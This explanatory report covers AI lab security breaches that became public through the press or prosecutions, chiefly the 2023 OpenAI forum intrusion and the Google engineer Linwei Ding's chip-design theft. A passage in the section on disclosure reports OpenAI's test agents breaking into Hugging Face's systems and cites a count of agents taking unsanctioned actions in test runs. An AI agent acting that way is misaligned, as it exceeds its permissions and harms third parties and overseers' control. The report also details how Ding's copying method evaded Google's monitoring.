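# Security Breaches at AI Labs That Became Public Only Through Press Reports or Prosecutions

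## What a lab security breach is and how one becomes public

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A security breach at a lab is unauthorised access to its systems or unauthorised removal of its confidential information. Labs announce some breaches themselves. Others become public a year or more later, when a journalist or prosecutor reveals them. Any estimate of how many breaches never become public starts from two of these cases, one at OpenAI and one at Google.

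In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its AI from a forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not disclose the breach publicly. The public learned of it from a New York Times report on 4 July 2024, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

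Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. The public learned of it in March 2024 from an indictment, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026, but the judge later threw out the economic espionage counts and upheld those for theft of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

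### What a lab has that is worth stealing

Training a model on a large dataset produces a list of numbers, called the model weights, and whoever has them can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, treats the weights as the asset to guard most closely because they contain the result of everything else a lab pays for. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Running a stolen copy would take only computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights. The thief can immediately use the model without the restrictions and monitoring that the lab applies to its customers, so the harm reaches beyond the lab. The lab cannot recall the weights once copies are circulating. RAND counted one case, and arguably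 a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The defender's one advantage is that the weights of leading models run to terabytes, so copying them is comparatively easy to notice.

Algorithmic secrets are a lab's unpublished knowledge of how to design and train its models, such as a better architecture, a way of cleaning data or a training recipe. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts stealing these secrets with stealing a model's weights. Stolen weights give the thief one working model, while a stolen method gives them no model but can be applied to every model they train from then on. Using the method takes computing power, data and engineers, but a thief without these can still sell it to someone who has them. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models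 on people's judgements of their answers. Anyone who had obtained this technique before it was published could have made each of their later models much more usable.

The value of such knowledge can be roughly estimated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who stole methods two years ahead of their own would need only about an eighth of the computing power to reach the same performance. This probably overstates the thief's gain, because much of the progress behind the estimate was published, but even a fraction of that gain would be large.

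These secrets are also much harder to protect than weights. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to pass on in an ordinary conversation. The OpenAI hacker never reached the systems where the company houses and builds its AI, but that is much less reassuring if the staff forum on its latest technology contained algorithmic secrets.

Ding took designs for chips and data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the architecture of Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data between them. The harm is mostly commercial and strategic, and it is slow because someone still has to get the hardware made and build the data centre. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer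 by copying and modifying Google's technology. Such designs, like many algorithmic secrets, can qualify as trade secrets, which are valuable information that the law protects if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret.

Customer data includes people's conversations with chatbots, which can be as private as medical records. Its theft harms the customers more than the lab. Whether customer data was stolen can also determine whether the public learns of a breach. OpenAI's executives did not tell the public about the 2023 intrusion, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

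### Intrusion and insider theft

An intrusion is a breach by someone outside the company, as in the OpenAI case. Insider theft, as in the Google case, is a breach by someone with legitimate access who takes information out. The two leave different traces. A security team can look for an intruder doing something nobody should be doing, such as exploiting a software flaw or logging in with a stolen password, whereas an insider opens files their job requires. Google had given Ding access to the confidential material, so only the copying was unauthorized, and the indictment describes a method of disguising the copies that got past the company's automated checks.

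For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff at leading AI companies, who generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Participants consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated recruiting staff and similar human routes as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. These are judgements about what could work and don't measure how often such attacks have happened.

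These categories can overlap. An outsider may bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired, so that an insider commits the theft on the outsider's behalf. An intruder using an employee's password may look exactly like that employee in the logs. An engineer who talks too freely at a conference reveals confidential information without breaking into anything or copying a file, so there is no log to examine.

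### From the event to the public

Between a breach and a headline there are usually five steps:

1. Someone gets into the lab's systems or takes information out.
2. The lab detects it, which may be much later.
3. The people who noticed tell managers with the power to act.
4. The lab tells an authority, such as the police or a regulator.
5. The lab, or somebody else, tells the public.

The order is not fixed. An authority or another company may notice the breach first and warn the lab, and a newspaper report can take the news directly from the third step to the last. News of a breach can also stop at any step, and in the public cases it stopped at several different ones.

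The uploads for which Ding was charged ended in spring 2023, and Ding was still working at Google that December. As far as the public account shows, Google did not know about the theft during those months. In 2023, OpenAI's executives and entire staff knew about a breach there, but the company did not disclose it. The executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not consider the breach a threat to national security. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

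A more recent case shows how news of a problem can be held up before it reaches people who can act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) report in *Deviant Machines* that a team inside OpenAI had seen agents behaving problematically in late May and had raised it, but did not get an adequate response.

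Whether a lab must take the fourth step depends on the law, which is recent and patchy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

The public may never hear of a breach because the lab didn't detect it, or because the lab detected it and kept quiet. Ordinary crimes go unreported in both ways too. In an open textbook, Sanchez and McLean include among the reasons that victims may not know a crime occurred and that they may not think it worth reporting.

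When a lab keeps a breach quiet, people inside know about it, so somebody can leak the story, a court can order documents, or a law can compel a report. None of these helps if the lab never detected the breach, because nobody inside has anything to reveal. Even under a strict reporting law that works perfectly, an honest lab would say it knows of no breach. Better monitoring can help, as can a look-back search, which is a review of old logs for incidents that nobody noticed or reported at the time.

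### The disclosure routes

A disclosure route is the way a breach first became public. There are six, and each one depends on something different having happened beforehand.

- **The lab itself.** The lab has to detect the breach and then decide, or be obliged, to publish.
- **The press.** A journalist needs a source who knows and will talk. The New York Times had two, both anonymous.
- **A prosecution.** Investigators need a suspect, evidence that will stand up in court and, in practice, the lab's help. Google has said that it cooperated with law enforcement in the Ding case. Prosecutors also decide when to unseal the charges.
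- **A lawsuit.** A lab that sues a former employee or a competitor has to accept that some of the story will become public.
- **An outside researcher.** In July 2024 an engineer with no role at OpenAI pointed out on social media that the ChatGPT app for Mac computers stored users' conversations unencrypted, as Fortune (2024) reported. That was a flaw which would have let a hacker read them, with no known theft, but an outsider can expose an actual breach in the same manner.
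- **Another victim.** Hugging Face announced the July 2026 attack on its systems on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Outside researchers and other victims are especially useful for finding what labs miss, because they don't have to wait for the lab to notice anything. But they see only what is visible from outside the lab. Thousands of people can look for flaws in an app that anyone can download, and an attack on another company leaves traces on that company's servers. An employee who quietly copies a training recipe leaves no such evidence for outsiders to find.

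### The dark figure

Criminologists call events that happened but appear in no record the "dark figure". By the end of the nineteenth century, according to the encyclopedia entry *Statistics*, critics were already objecting that court and prison figures missed crime that was "undetected, unreported, unacted upon, or unrecorded". News of a lab breach can stop at the same points.

The classic treatment of unrecorded crime is *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967). Biderman and Reiss described a dispute between "realists", who wanted statistics to capture as much as possible of the crime that takes place, and "institutionalists", who held that crime has a valid meaning only through society's organised response to it. They concluded that, for any new way of finding unrecorded crime, which events it picks out matters more than how many it reveals. They argued that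 every set of crime statistics consists of events that some institution has defined, captured and processed.

Surveys of victims are the best-known attempt to measure crime without relying on police records. Biderman, Dodge and their co-authors describe one that the United States established in 1973, which interviewed nearly 132,000 people twice a year and separated the crimes they had reported to the police from those they had not. Such surveys can count crimes that victims kept to themselves, but not those they never noticed. The method would also be awkward to use with AI labs, because there are so few of them that a promise of anonymity would offer little protection.

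Anyone who studies lab breaches from public cases is therefore working with a selected sample, and what made those cases public may have nothing to do with how common or serious breaches are. Lemieux and Abouzeid face the same problem with their 18 incidents of AI agents breaking rules. An incident could enter their collection only if somebody observed it and somebody disclosed it, so they decline to estimate how often such incidents happen. With one exception, they also lack denominators, meaning counts of the occasions on which something could have gone wrong. The exception is the UK AI Security Institute, which reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, a rate of about 8% for those tests. There is no such total for the OpenAI intrusion or the Google theft. Lemieux and Abouzeid also left out incidents known only through press coverage, a rule that would exclude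 a case like OpenAI's in 2023.

The publicly known cases are unrepresentative as well as incomplete. Prosecution is more likely when the thief is a named person within reach of the courts, so court cases tend to reveal employees and miss foreign intelligence services. Press reports tend to reveal breaches that many people inside the company know about and some are unhappy with. OpenAI staff, for example, heard about a breach at an all-hands meeting, and one employee later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to protect its secrets. A skilled intruder whom nobody notices is unlikely to come to light by either route. In RAND's 2024 study, several experts said that a few advanced methods of attack had been used in practice, though there is no public evidence of those uses. They were discussing computer security in general and gave no number and named no AI lab,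 so their testimony shows only that some attacks never become public.

Delays also affect which breaches are publicly known at any given time. A newspaper reported the OpenAI intrusion about fifteen months after the staff meeting, and the indictment in the Google theft came nearly twenty-two months after the first upload. If delays like these are typical, a count of 2026 breaches made that December would be far too low, even if all of them eventually became public.

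## The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages

Nearly everything the public knows about the OpenAI intrusion comes from one New York Times article, Cade Metz's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024), which other papers reprinted. Metz got the details from two anonymous sources. OpenAI has since confirmed the incident but few of the details. Other coverage added little evidence. Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024), for example, credited the details to the Times and its two sources.

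### What the hacker reached

The hacker got into the staff forum but not into the systems where OpenAI builds its AI. According to a subheading on Metz's article, the breach did not reveal the code behind those systems. Metz did not report how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted, how many messages the hacker read or which projects those messages were about. Messages on a forum like this could cover anything from slow computers to the training method for the next model, so the harm could have been trivial or large.

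The statement about what the hacker did not reach is also hard to assess. It came from the same two people, and OpenAI could be confident of it only after searching the logs of its other systems for signs of the intruder. Employees at many companies paste passwords and access keys into work chats, and an intruder who finds them can try them on other systems. OpenAI may well have checked for this, but it has not published what it checked.

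The executives told staff about the intrusion in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's copy of Metz's article. Some employees feared that China or another foreign adversary could steal the company's technology too, and some asked how seriously OpenAI was taking security.

### Why OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI

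The executives chose not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. Leaving aside what the law required, this makes some sense as a way to decide whom to warn. Customers whose conversations have leaked may need to protect themselves, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have acted usefully on the news that a hacker had read a staff forum. An announcement might also have encouraged other hackers.

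Under a rule of announcing only thefts of customer data, a lab could also stay silent about stolen training recipes, chip designs or model weights, including those of its most capable model. The rule protects customers, but the employees who were worried about China were thinking of harm to the whole country.

The executives also said they believed the hacker was a private individual, and this is usually taken as their reason for not calling the FBI. Metz put the two facts next to each other without writing that one caused the other. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), which summarised Metz's article four days later, made the connection explicit. This is the natural reading, but the executives may have had other reasons.

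OpenAI could have gained a good idea of who the hacker was in several ways. The hacker might have contacted the company to boast, demand money or point out the flaw, or might have carelessly left behind a home internet address or a username that also appeared elsewhere. OpenAI might also have hired a security firm to trace the intrusion. Neither Metz's article nor OpenAI's statements to the press mention any of these, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the company's evidence about the hacker's identity was.

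Even strong grounds for believing that the hacker had no government ties would have offered limited reassurance. A company may find no such ties because none exist or because someone has hidden them. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer specialising in cybersecurity, told Jackson that "state-backed cybercrime groups and mercenaries" were aggressively targeting AI companies, and a mercenary could look much like a private individual. A hacker working alone could also have sold the material to a government afterwards.

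A company lacks the powers needed to check any of this. The FBI can obtain court orders for the records of internet and email providers, and it can compare the traces of one intrusion with those of others it has investigated. OpenAI's executives therefore relied on a belief about the hacker that they could not fully test without the kind of investigation they had decided they didn't need. Even if the belief was correct, it was a weak reason for not involving the police, because breaking into a company's systems is a crime whether or not a government is behind it.

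In the executives' defence, the stakes looked lower then. Metz wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence that current AI was a significant risk to national security. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times that the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society if somebody else owned it. A company that calls in the FBI also loses some control over the inquiry and over who hears about it. If OpenAI had solid evidence that the hacker was an amateur, keeping quiet was a defensible decision in 2023, though it would be much harder to defend now that models are far more capable.

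### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

The employee who sent OpenAI's board a memo about security was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He described what had happened in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, a month before the Times article.

By this account, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. A few colleagues and a couple of senior managers read it, and most of them called it helpful. A few weeks later, what he called "a major security incident" prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members. Days later he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy about this, apparently because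 the board had started pressing them about security. The human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said someone from the department also told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported the dismissal, citing one person with knowledge of it. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything the human brain can do. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster, and he said colleagues shared safety ideas this way all the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about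 planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

By Aschenbrenner's own account, OpenAI had other complaints, including that he had not been forthcoming about who had received the document. But he said the company told him explicitly that the security memo was the reason it was firing him and not just warning him. Patel asked whether this meant sending the memo to the board, and Aschenbrenner replied that it meant the warning he had received for doing so.

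OpenAI did not answer a request for comment, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8* that the company had still not replied more than a week after the interview. In July, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims.

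These versions conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI could have dismissed Aschenbrenner over the document and treated him more harshly because he already had a warning on file. It could then say, without lying, that his security concerns had nothing to do with the dismissal and that it had objected to how he raised them. Aschenbrenner conceded to Patel that he had not always been diplomatic. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into*, quoted a current OpenAI researcher who had found his bluntness with senior managers alarming.

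The disciplinary warning matters more than the dismissal in judging how many breaches stay hidden. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI disciplined an employee for telling its board about a security weakness, and colleagues who knew would have had a reason not to raise their own concerns. Bourgeois's statement to the Times did not address the warning.

### One incident or two

Bourgeois also said that OpenAI disputed Aschenbrenner's description of "this incident, which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined". But the incident he described came a few weeks after he wrote an internal memo, so he must already have been working at OpenAI. Both can be right only if they were talking about different incidents.

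The other available dates support Bourgeois's date for the forum intrusion. Aschenbrenner worked for a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. According to Patel's interview, Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI when the superalignment team had just started. OpenAI had promised that team 20% of its computing power, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, dated the promise to July 2023 in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

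Aschenbrenner also told Patel that he left OpenAI right before his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after joining. If his cliff was at one year, his dismissal in April 2024 means that he joined no earlier than April 2023, around the time that the executives told staff about the intrusion or later. An incident a few weeks after his memo would then have happened in the late spring of 2023 at the earliest, when staff already knew about the forum intrusion.

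There may therefore have been a second incident. If so, Metz linked Aschenbrenner's podcast remark to the wrong event when he wrote that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach". Bourgeois's reply would have been accurate about the forum intrusion but would not have addressed what Aschenbrenner was describing. OpenAI would also have had another breach or near miss in 2023, serious enough for an employee to call it major, that the public knows of only from a passing remark in a podcast more than four hours long.

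Alternatively, there may have been only one incident, and Aschenbrenner got the order wrong. He was speaking from memory about events of the previous year. He might have written the memo, then heard about the forum intrusion from colleagues, and later remembered the intrusion as having happened at that point. But he also said that the incident prompted him to go to the board. According to OpenAI, the board had known about the forum intrusion since before he joined, so raising it urgently would have been odd unless he did not know that.

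Bourgeois could also have been wrong about the order. But if the forum intrusion followed the memo, Aschenbrenner would have to have been at OpenAI by the beginning of 2023, which is very hard to reconcile with the launch of the superalignment team or with the cliff.

A correction to Patel's transcript provides one more clue. A footnote to the words "major security incident" withdraws an earlier link because the linked item was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. This would come close to proving that there were two incidents if the link led to Metz's article, but would prove nothing if it led to an unrelated security problem. The footnote does not identify the linked item or date the correction.

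The conflict is not apparent in every copy of the Times article. The version in The Star omits Bourgeois's statement that the incident preceded Aschenbrenner's arrival and the statement that executives informed the board. The Times probably revised the text after some papers had already republished it.

It is unclear from the public record whether this episode revealed one serious security incident at OpenAI in 2023 or two, though the dates fit two better. The question could be settled if someone published evidence such as Aschenbrenner's start date, the date on the memo, his message to the board members and OpenAI's own list of security incidents.

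### What OpenAI and Congress did next

A few days after the Times article, an OpenAI spokesperson told Jackson that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", as it had told its board and employees the year before. The statement confirmed on the record that there was an incident in or before 2023 and that the company had told its board and staff. The wording also suggests that OpenAI had found a specific weakness. The statement did not cover what that weakness was, what the hacker took or how the company had identified the hacker.

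On 22 July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) sent Altman twelve numbered questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices, requesting answers by 13 August. Their letter cited the Times article twice. Among other things, they asked what the company was doing to prevent "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing its models, research or intellectual property, and whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. They did not ask about the intrusion itself, including when OpenAI had detected it, what the hacker had read, or why the company had not called the FBI.

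OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied around the end of July. According to NDTV, he repeated the promise of computing power for safety research, pledged not to enforce most agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company, and pointed to a new safety and security committee. NDTV's account does not mention the intrusion. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* lists posts that OpenAI published on X around the same time. As listed, they covered the committee, OpenAI's framework for assessing dangerous capabilities and its revision of employment contracts, among other things, but not the intrusion.

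The senators missed a good opportunity by not asking OpenAI directly who the hacker was. OpenAI did not have to answer them, but the question would have forced it either to explain its belief or to visibly avoid doing so. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked direct questions of this kind when they wrote to OpenAI in 2026 about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, including when and how the company first learned of the incident and whether it learned before Hugging Face did.

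### What two anonymous sources can and cannot establish

Some parts of Metz's article are more trustworthy than others. OpenAI has confirmed that there was an incident and that it told its board and employees, so both are almost certain. The account of what executives said at the April 2023 meeting is also fairly reliable. Many people would have been present, two sources described it, and in its quoted remarks OpenAI disputed other claims in the article but not this one.

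The account of what the hacker did and did not take is less certain, because Metz's two sources may not have learned the facts separately. If both were ordinary employees who heard about the intrusion at the meeting, they were repeating what the executives had told them, and their agreement shows only that they remembered it the same way. The account would be much stronger if one of them had worked on the investigation. Metz had to protect the sources and described them only as familiar with the incident.

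The hacker's identity is the least certain part of the account. The sources could report only what the executives believed, and that belief could be wrong even if the sources reported it accurately.

The Times had also sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, which Metz disclosed in the article. The lawsuit might have made the paper keen to publish bad news about the company. OpenAI's confirmation removes most of the doubt about the basic facts, but bias could still have affected which details the paper emphasised.

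The story could easily have stayed inside OpenAI. For it to become public, the company had to notice the hacker, executives had to tell the whole staff rather than only the board and the people fixing the problem, and two people had to be willing to talk to a reporter. In a letter published in June 2024, current and former employees of AI labs complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking publicly about risks. The four current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously. William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee who signed by name, later appended the letter to testimony before the Senate.

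Aschenbrenner's interview may also have helped. When he left OpenAI, the company offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed an exit agreement, but he refused. He and Patel agreed that an employee who had signed one quite possibly could not have given the interview. Metz's article appeared a month later and mentioned the interview, so the remark about a major incident may have prompted Metz to investigate. If that remark was about a second incident, Metz may have uncovered the forum intrusion while looking into a different breach that the public still knows nothing about.

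## The prosecution of Google engineer Linwei Ding

Much more is publicly known about Linwei Ding's theft from Google than about the OpenAI intrusion, because prosecutors had to prove their case to a jury. Google's investigators testified in court, where defence lawyers could challenge their evidence. Most of the detail comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's second indictment, *Superseding Indictment* (2025), and from The Wire China (2026), which had a reporter at the trial. Google's monitoring caught Ding once, in December 2023, but over a small batch of files that were not part of the charges. Google found the main theft only after someone outside the company passed on news of Ding's start-up.

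### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. Many of the chips there are Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google designs to speed up the calculations that neural networks need. According to the indictment, a TPU has four main parts. One does most of the calculation, another handles sparse data (data consisting mostly of zeros), a third gives the chip access to memory, and a fourth exchanges data with other TPUs. Google puts several TPUs into a machine, fills racks with these machines and connects the racks, so that thousands of chips can work on one model. The data centres also contain graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company and installs in machines it designs.

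Prosecutors divided the stolen trade secrets into seven categories. Three covered TPUs: the internal specifications of the chip's four parts, the design of the chips and the systems built from them, and the software that controls them. Two covered the hardware and software of Google's GPU systems, and the last two covered a component of its custom network card and the card's software. This material could show an engineer how Google gets thousands of chips to train a model together. None of the categories covered model weights or training methods.

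Published figures for the theft's size differ, partly because the known total grew. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files in the first indictment, in March 2024, and more than 1,000 in the second, eleven months later, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). At trial the government put the total at 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. It claimed 105 of these were trade secrets. The FBI had obtained a warrant for the contents of Ding's accounts two months before the first indictment, so the first public figure for a theft can be far too low even when investigators already have the files.

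### From the first upload to the charges

The indictment makes it possible to date almost every step.

| Date | Event | Days since first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files to a personal account | 0 |
| 2 May 2023 | Ding makes the last upload of this series | 346 |
| 24 November 2023 | Ding presents a start-up, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing | 552 |
| 2 December 2023 | Ding uploads more files to a second personal account, which Google notices | 560 |
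| 8 December 2023 | Ding signs an affidavit about having deleted all copies | 566 |
| 26 December 2023 | Ding resigns | 584 |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, searches its logs and finds the earlier uploads | 587 |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches Ding's home | 595 |
| 6 March 2024 | Prosecutors unseal the first indictment | 655 |

Google took 587 days to discover the theft, and the public learned of it 68 days later. A law requiring the company to announce thefts as soon as it discovers them could have removed only those 68 days, about a tenth of the total delay.

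The December upload consisted of 66 files, according to The Wire China. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected that Ding might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December a senior investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding by video call. Ding claimed to have saved the files as evidence of his work at Google and denied looking for another job. Fuller noticed that the room was very dark. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m., while it was 9 a.m. in California.

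Ding then signed what Google calls a self-deletion affidavit, which stated that Ding had searched all personal devices and accounts for non-public Google information and permanently deleted every copy. Fuller closed the case. The files from 2022 and 2023 were still in the first personal account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's statement after the verdict, Ding downloaded them to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning, so the download came after the affidavit.

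Late on 28 December, according to The Wire China (the indictment gives the date as "on or about" the 29th), an outside source whom nobody has publicly identified told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's network access an hour later. The next morning Ding entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of exported files from a work laptop before the company locked it remotely. The laptop's logs recorded the deletion, and copies of the files remained in his personal account.

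Google detected and reported an upload of 66 files in December 2023, but prosecutors did not charge that upload. Every count in the indictment covers a period between 1 June 2022 and 17 April 2023, and Google's monitoring missed all the uploads that were charged. Many summaries of the case give Google more credit. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, for example, says the company detected the theft and reported it, and the indictment contains a heading to the same effect.

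The tip came about nine days before Ding was due to take a one-way flight to Beijing on 7 January 2024. Google might have found the uploads in that time without the tip, since an employee who resigns less than three weeks after denying any plan to leave is an obvious person to check. But neither the indictment nor The Wire China's account mentions such a check between his resignation and the tip.

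Google received the tip only because Ding needed publicity. MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that ran the event, published a write-up the next day that named Ding and included his boast that he had built Google's computing platform. The write-up had been online for more than a month when the news reached Google. A thief who raised money privately or already had a buyer would have had no reason to appear on stage.

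### What Google's controls did

Prosecutors listed Google's many security controls: guards, cameras, entry badges, two-factor authentication, a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers, restricted access to sensitive documents, and regular training. They had a reason to make the list long, because the charges depended on Google having taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

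The transfer monitoring failed because of how Ding copied the files. He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that this removed the details the monitoring software relied on, such as the identifiers of a document's authors and the folder it came from. The software could detect the PDF uploads but had little information linking them to confidential documents.

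On the first day, Ding uploaded 129 files to a personal account. Many of the files investigators later found had names matching internal codenames for Google's most advanced AI chips. A rule that searched outgoing file names for these codenames might have caught them, though Ding could have evaded it once he learned to rename the files.

Google cites the volume of data in its defence. The software that tracks uploads and downloads from company devices records about six million events a day, so even a filter that flagged one event in 100,000 would give investigators 60 alerts a day. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who follows Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". Some of that criticism relies on hindsight, but Google's failure to check Ding's location is hard to excuse.

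Google's system was supposed to raise an alert, called an "Impossible Location Signal", when an employee's badge and internet address placed them in different locations. Ding had asked an intern to scan his badge at the California office while he was in China. The intern did so on 4, 6 and 8 December, but Google failed to flag the mismatch. On 8 December, Fuller was questioning Ding about the uploaded files. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google told staff to return to the office, so badge records may have been unreliable evidence of where employees were.

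Other controls, including the affidavit, relied on the employee being honest. Google's employment agreement prohibited competing side work, but Ding never told Google about his job at one Chinese company or his founding of another.

Google had kept a record of the uploads for up to nineteen months, and its investigators found them soon after they started looking. If Fuller had run the same search on 8 December, Google would presumably have discovered the theft three weeks sooner and without outside help. A lab that keeps its logs long enough may therefore already hold evidence of thefts it has never noticed.

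### Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage

The first indictment charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. The second, in February 2025, charged him with fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secrets.

Trade secret theft and economic espionage cover the same acts, including copying, uploading or possessing a trade secret without permission, but they require different intent. To prove theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. To prove economic espionage, they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. The maximum penalty per count is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine for theft, and fifteen years and $5 million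 for espionage, according to Reuters.

Ding's lawyers tried to get the espionage counts dismissed before trial, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that Ding had disclosed nothing. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments in June 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and the benefit to the foreign government can be strategic or reputational. But he already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit China's government rather than simply profit from an opportunity it offered.

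### The two sides at trial

The prosecution's best evidence of intent was timing. Ding first uploaded files in May 2022, the same month as a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of the Beijing start-up Rongshu, which offered Ding the job of chief technology officer in June. Prosecutor Molly Priedeman told jurors that when potential investors wanted more technical detail, Ding uploaded more Google documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Priedeman also cited expert testimony that the documents would let Ding skip much of the design work for a system that had taken Google over ten years to build. At the Beijing event, Ding showed a slide proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

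Prosecutors also told the jury that Ding had set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president and used it to offer MiraclePlus a reference. When MiraclePlus asked for a call, Ding downloaded a program for disguising voices. This deception does not prove what Ding meant to do with the files, but it makes the defence's portrayal of him as a diligent note-taker harder to believe.

The defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets. Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already in Google's public patents. One item marked confidential was a picture of a cartoon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China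 Espionage Trial* (2026).

The argument that 160,000 people could read the documents was a strong criticism of Google's security but a weaker legal defence. It is difficult to reconcile such wide access with the indictment's description of the trade secrets as limited to employees whose jobs required them. But information can be available to a very large workforce and still be kept from competitors, and every Google employee had signed a confidentiality agreement covering it. The law requires reasonable protective measures, which need not be enough to stop a determined insider.

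The other main defence was that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the alleged secrets to anyone, or had opened the notes after uploading them. A defence expert, Steve Novak, thought it very implausible that anyone could reproduce Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. These points matter for judging the harm, but somebody can be guilty of stealing a trade secret without passing it on. They also don't rule out that Ding shared some of the contents in conversation.

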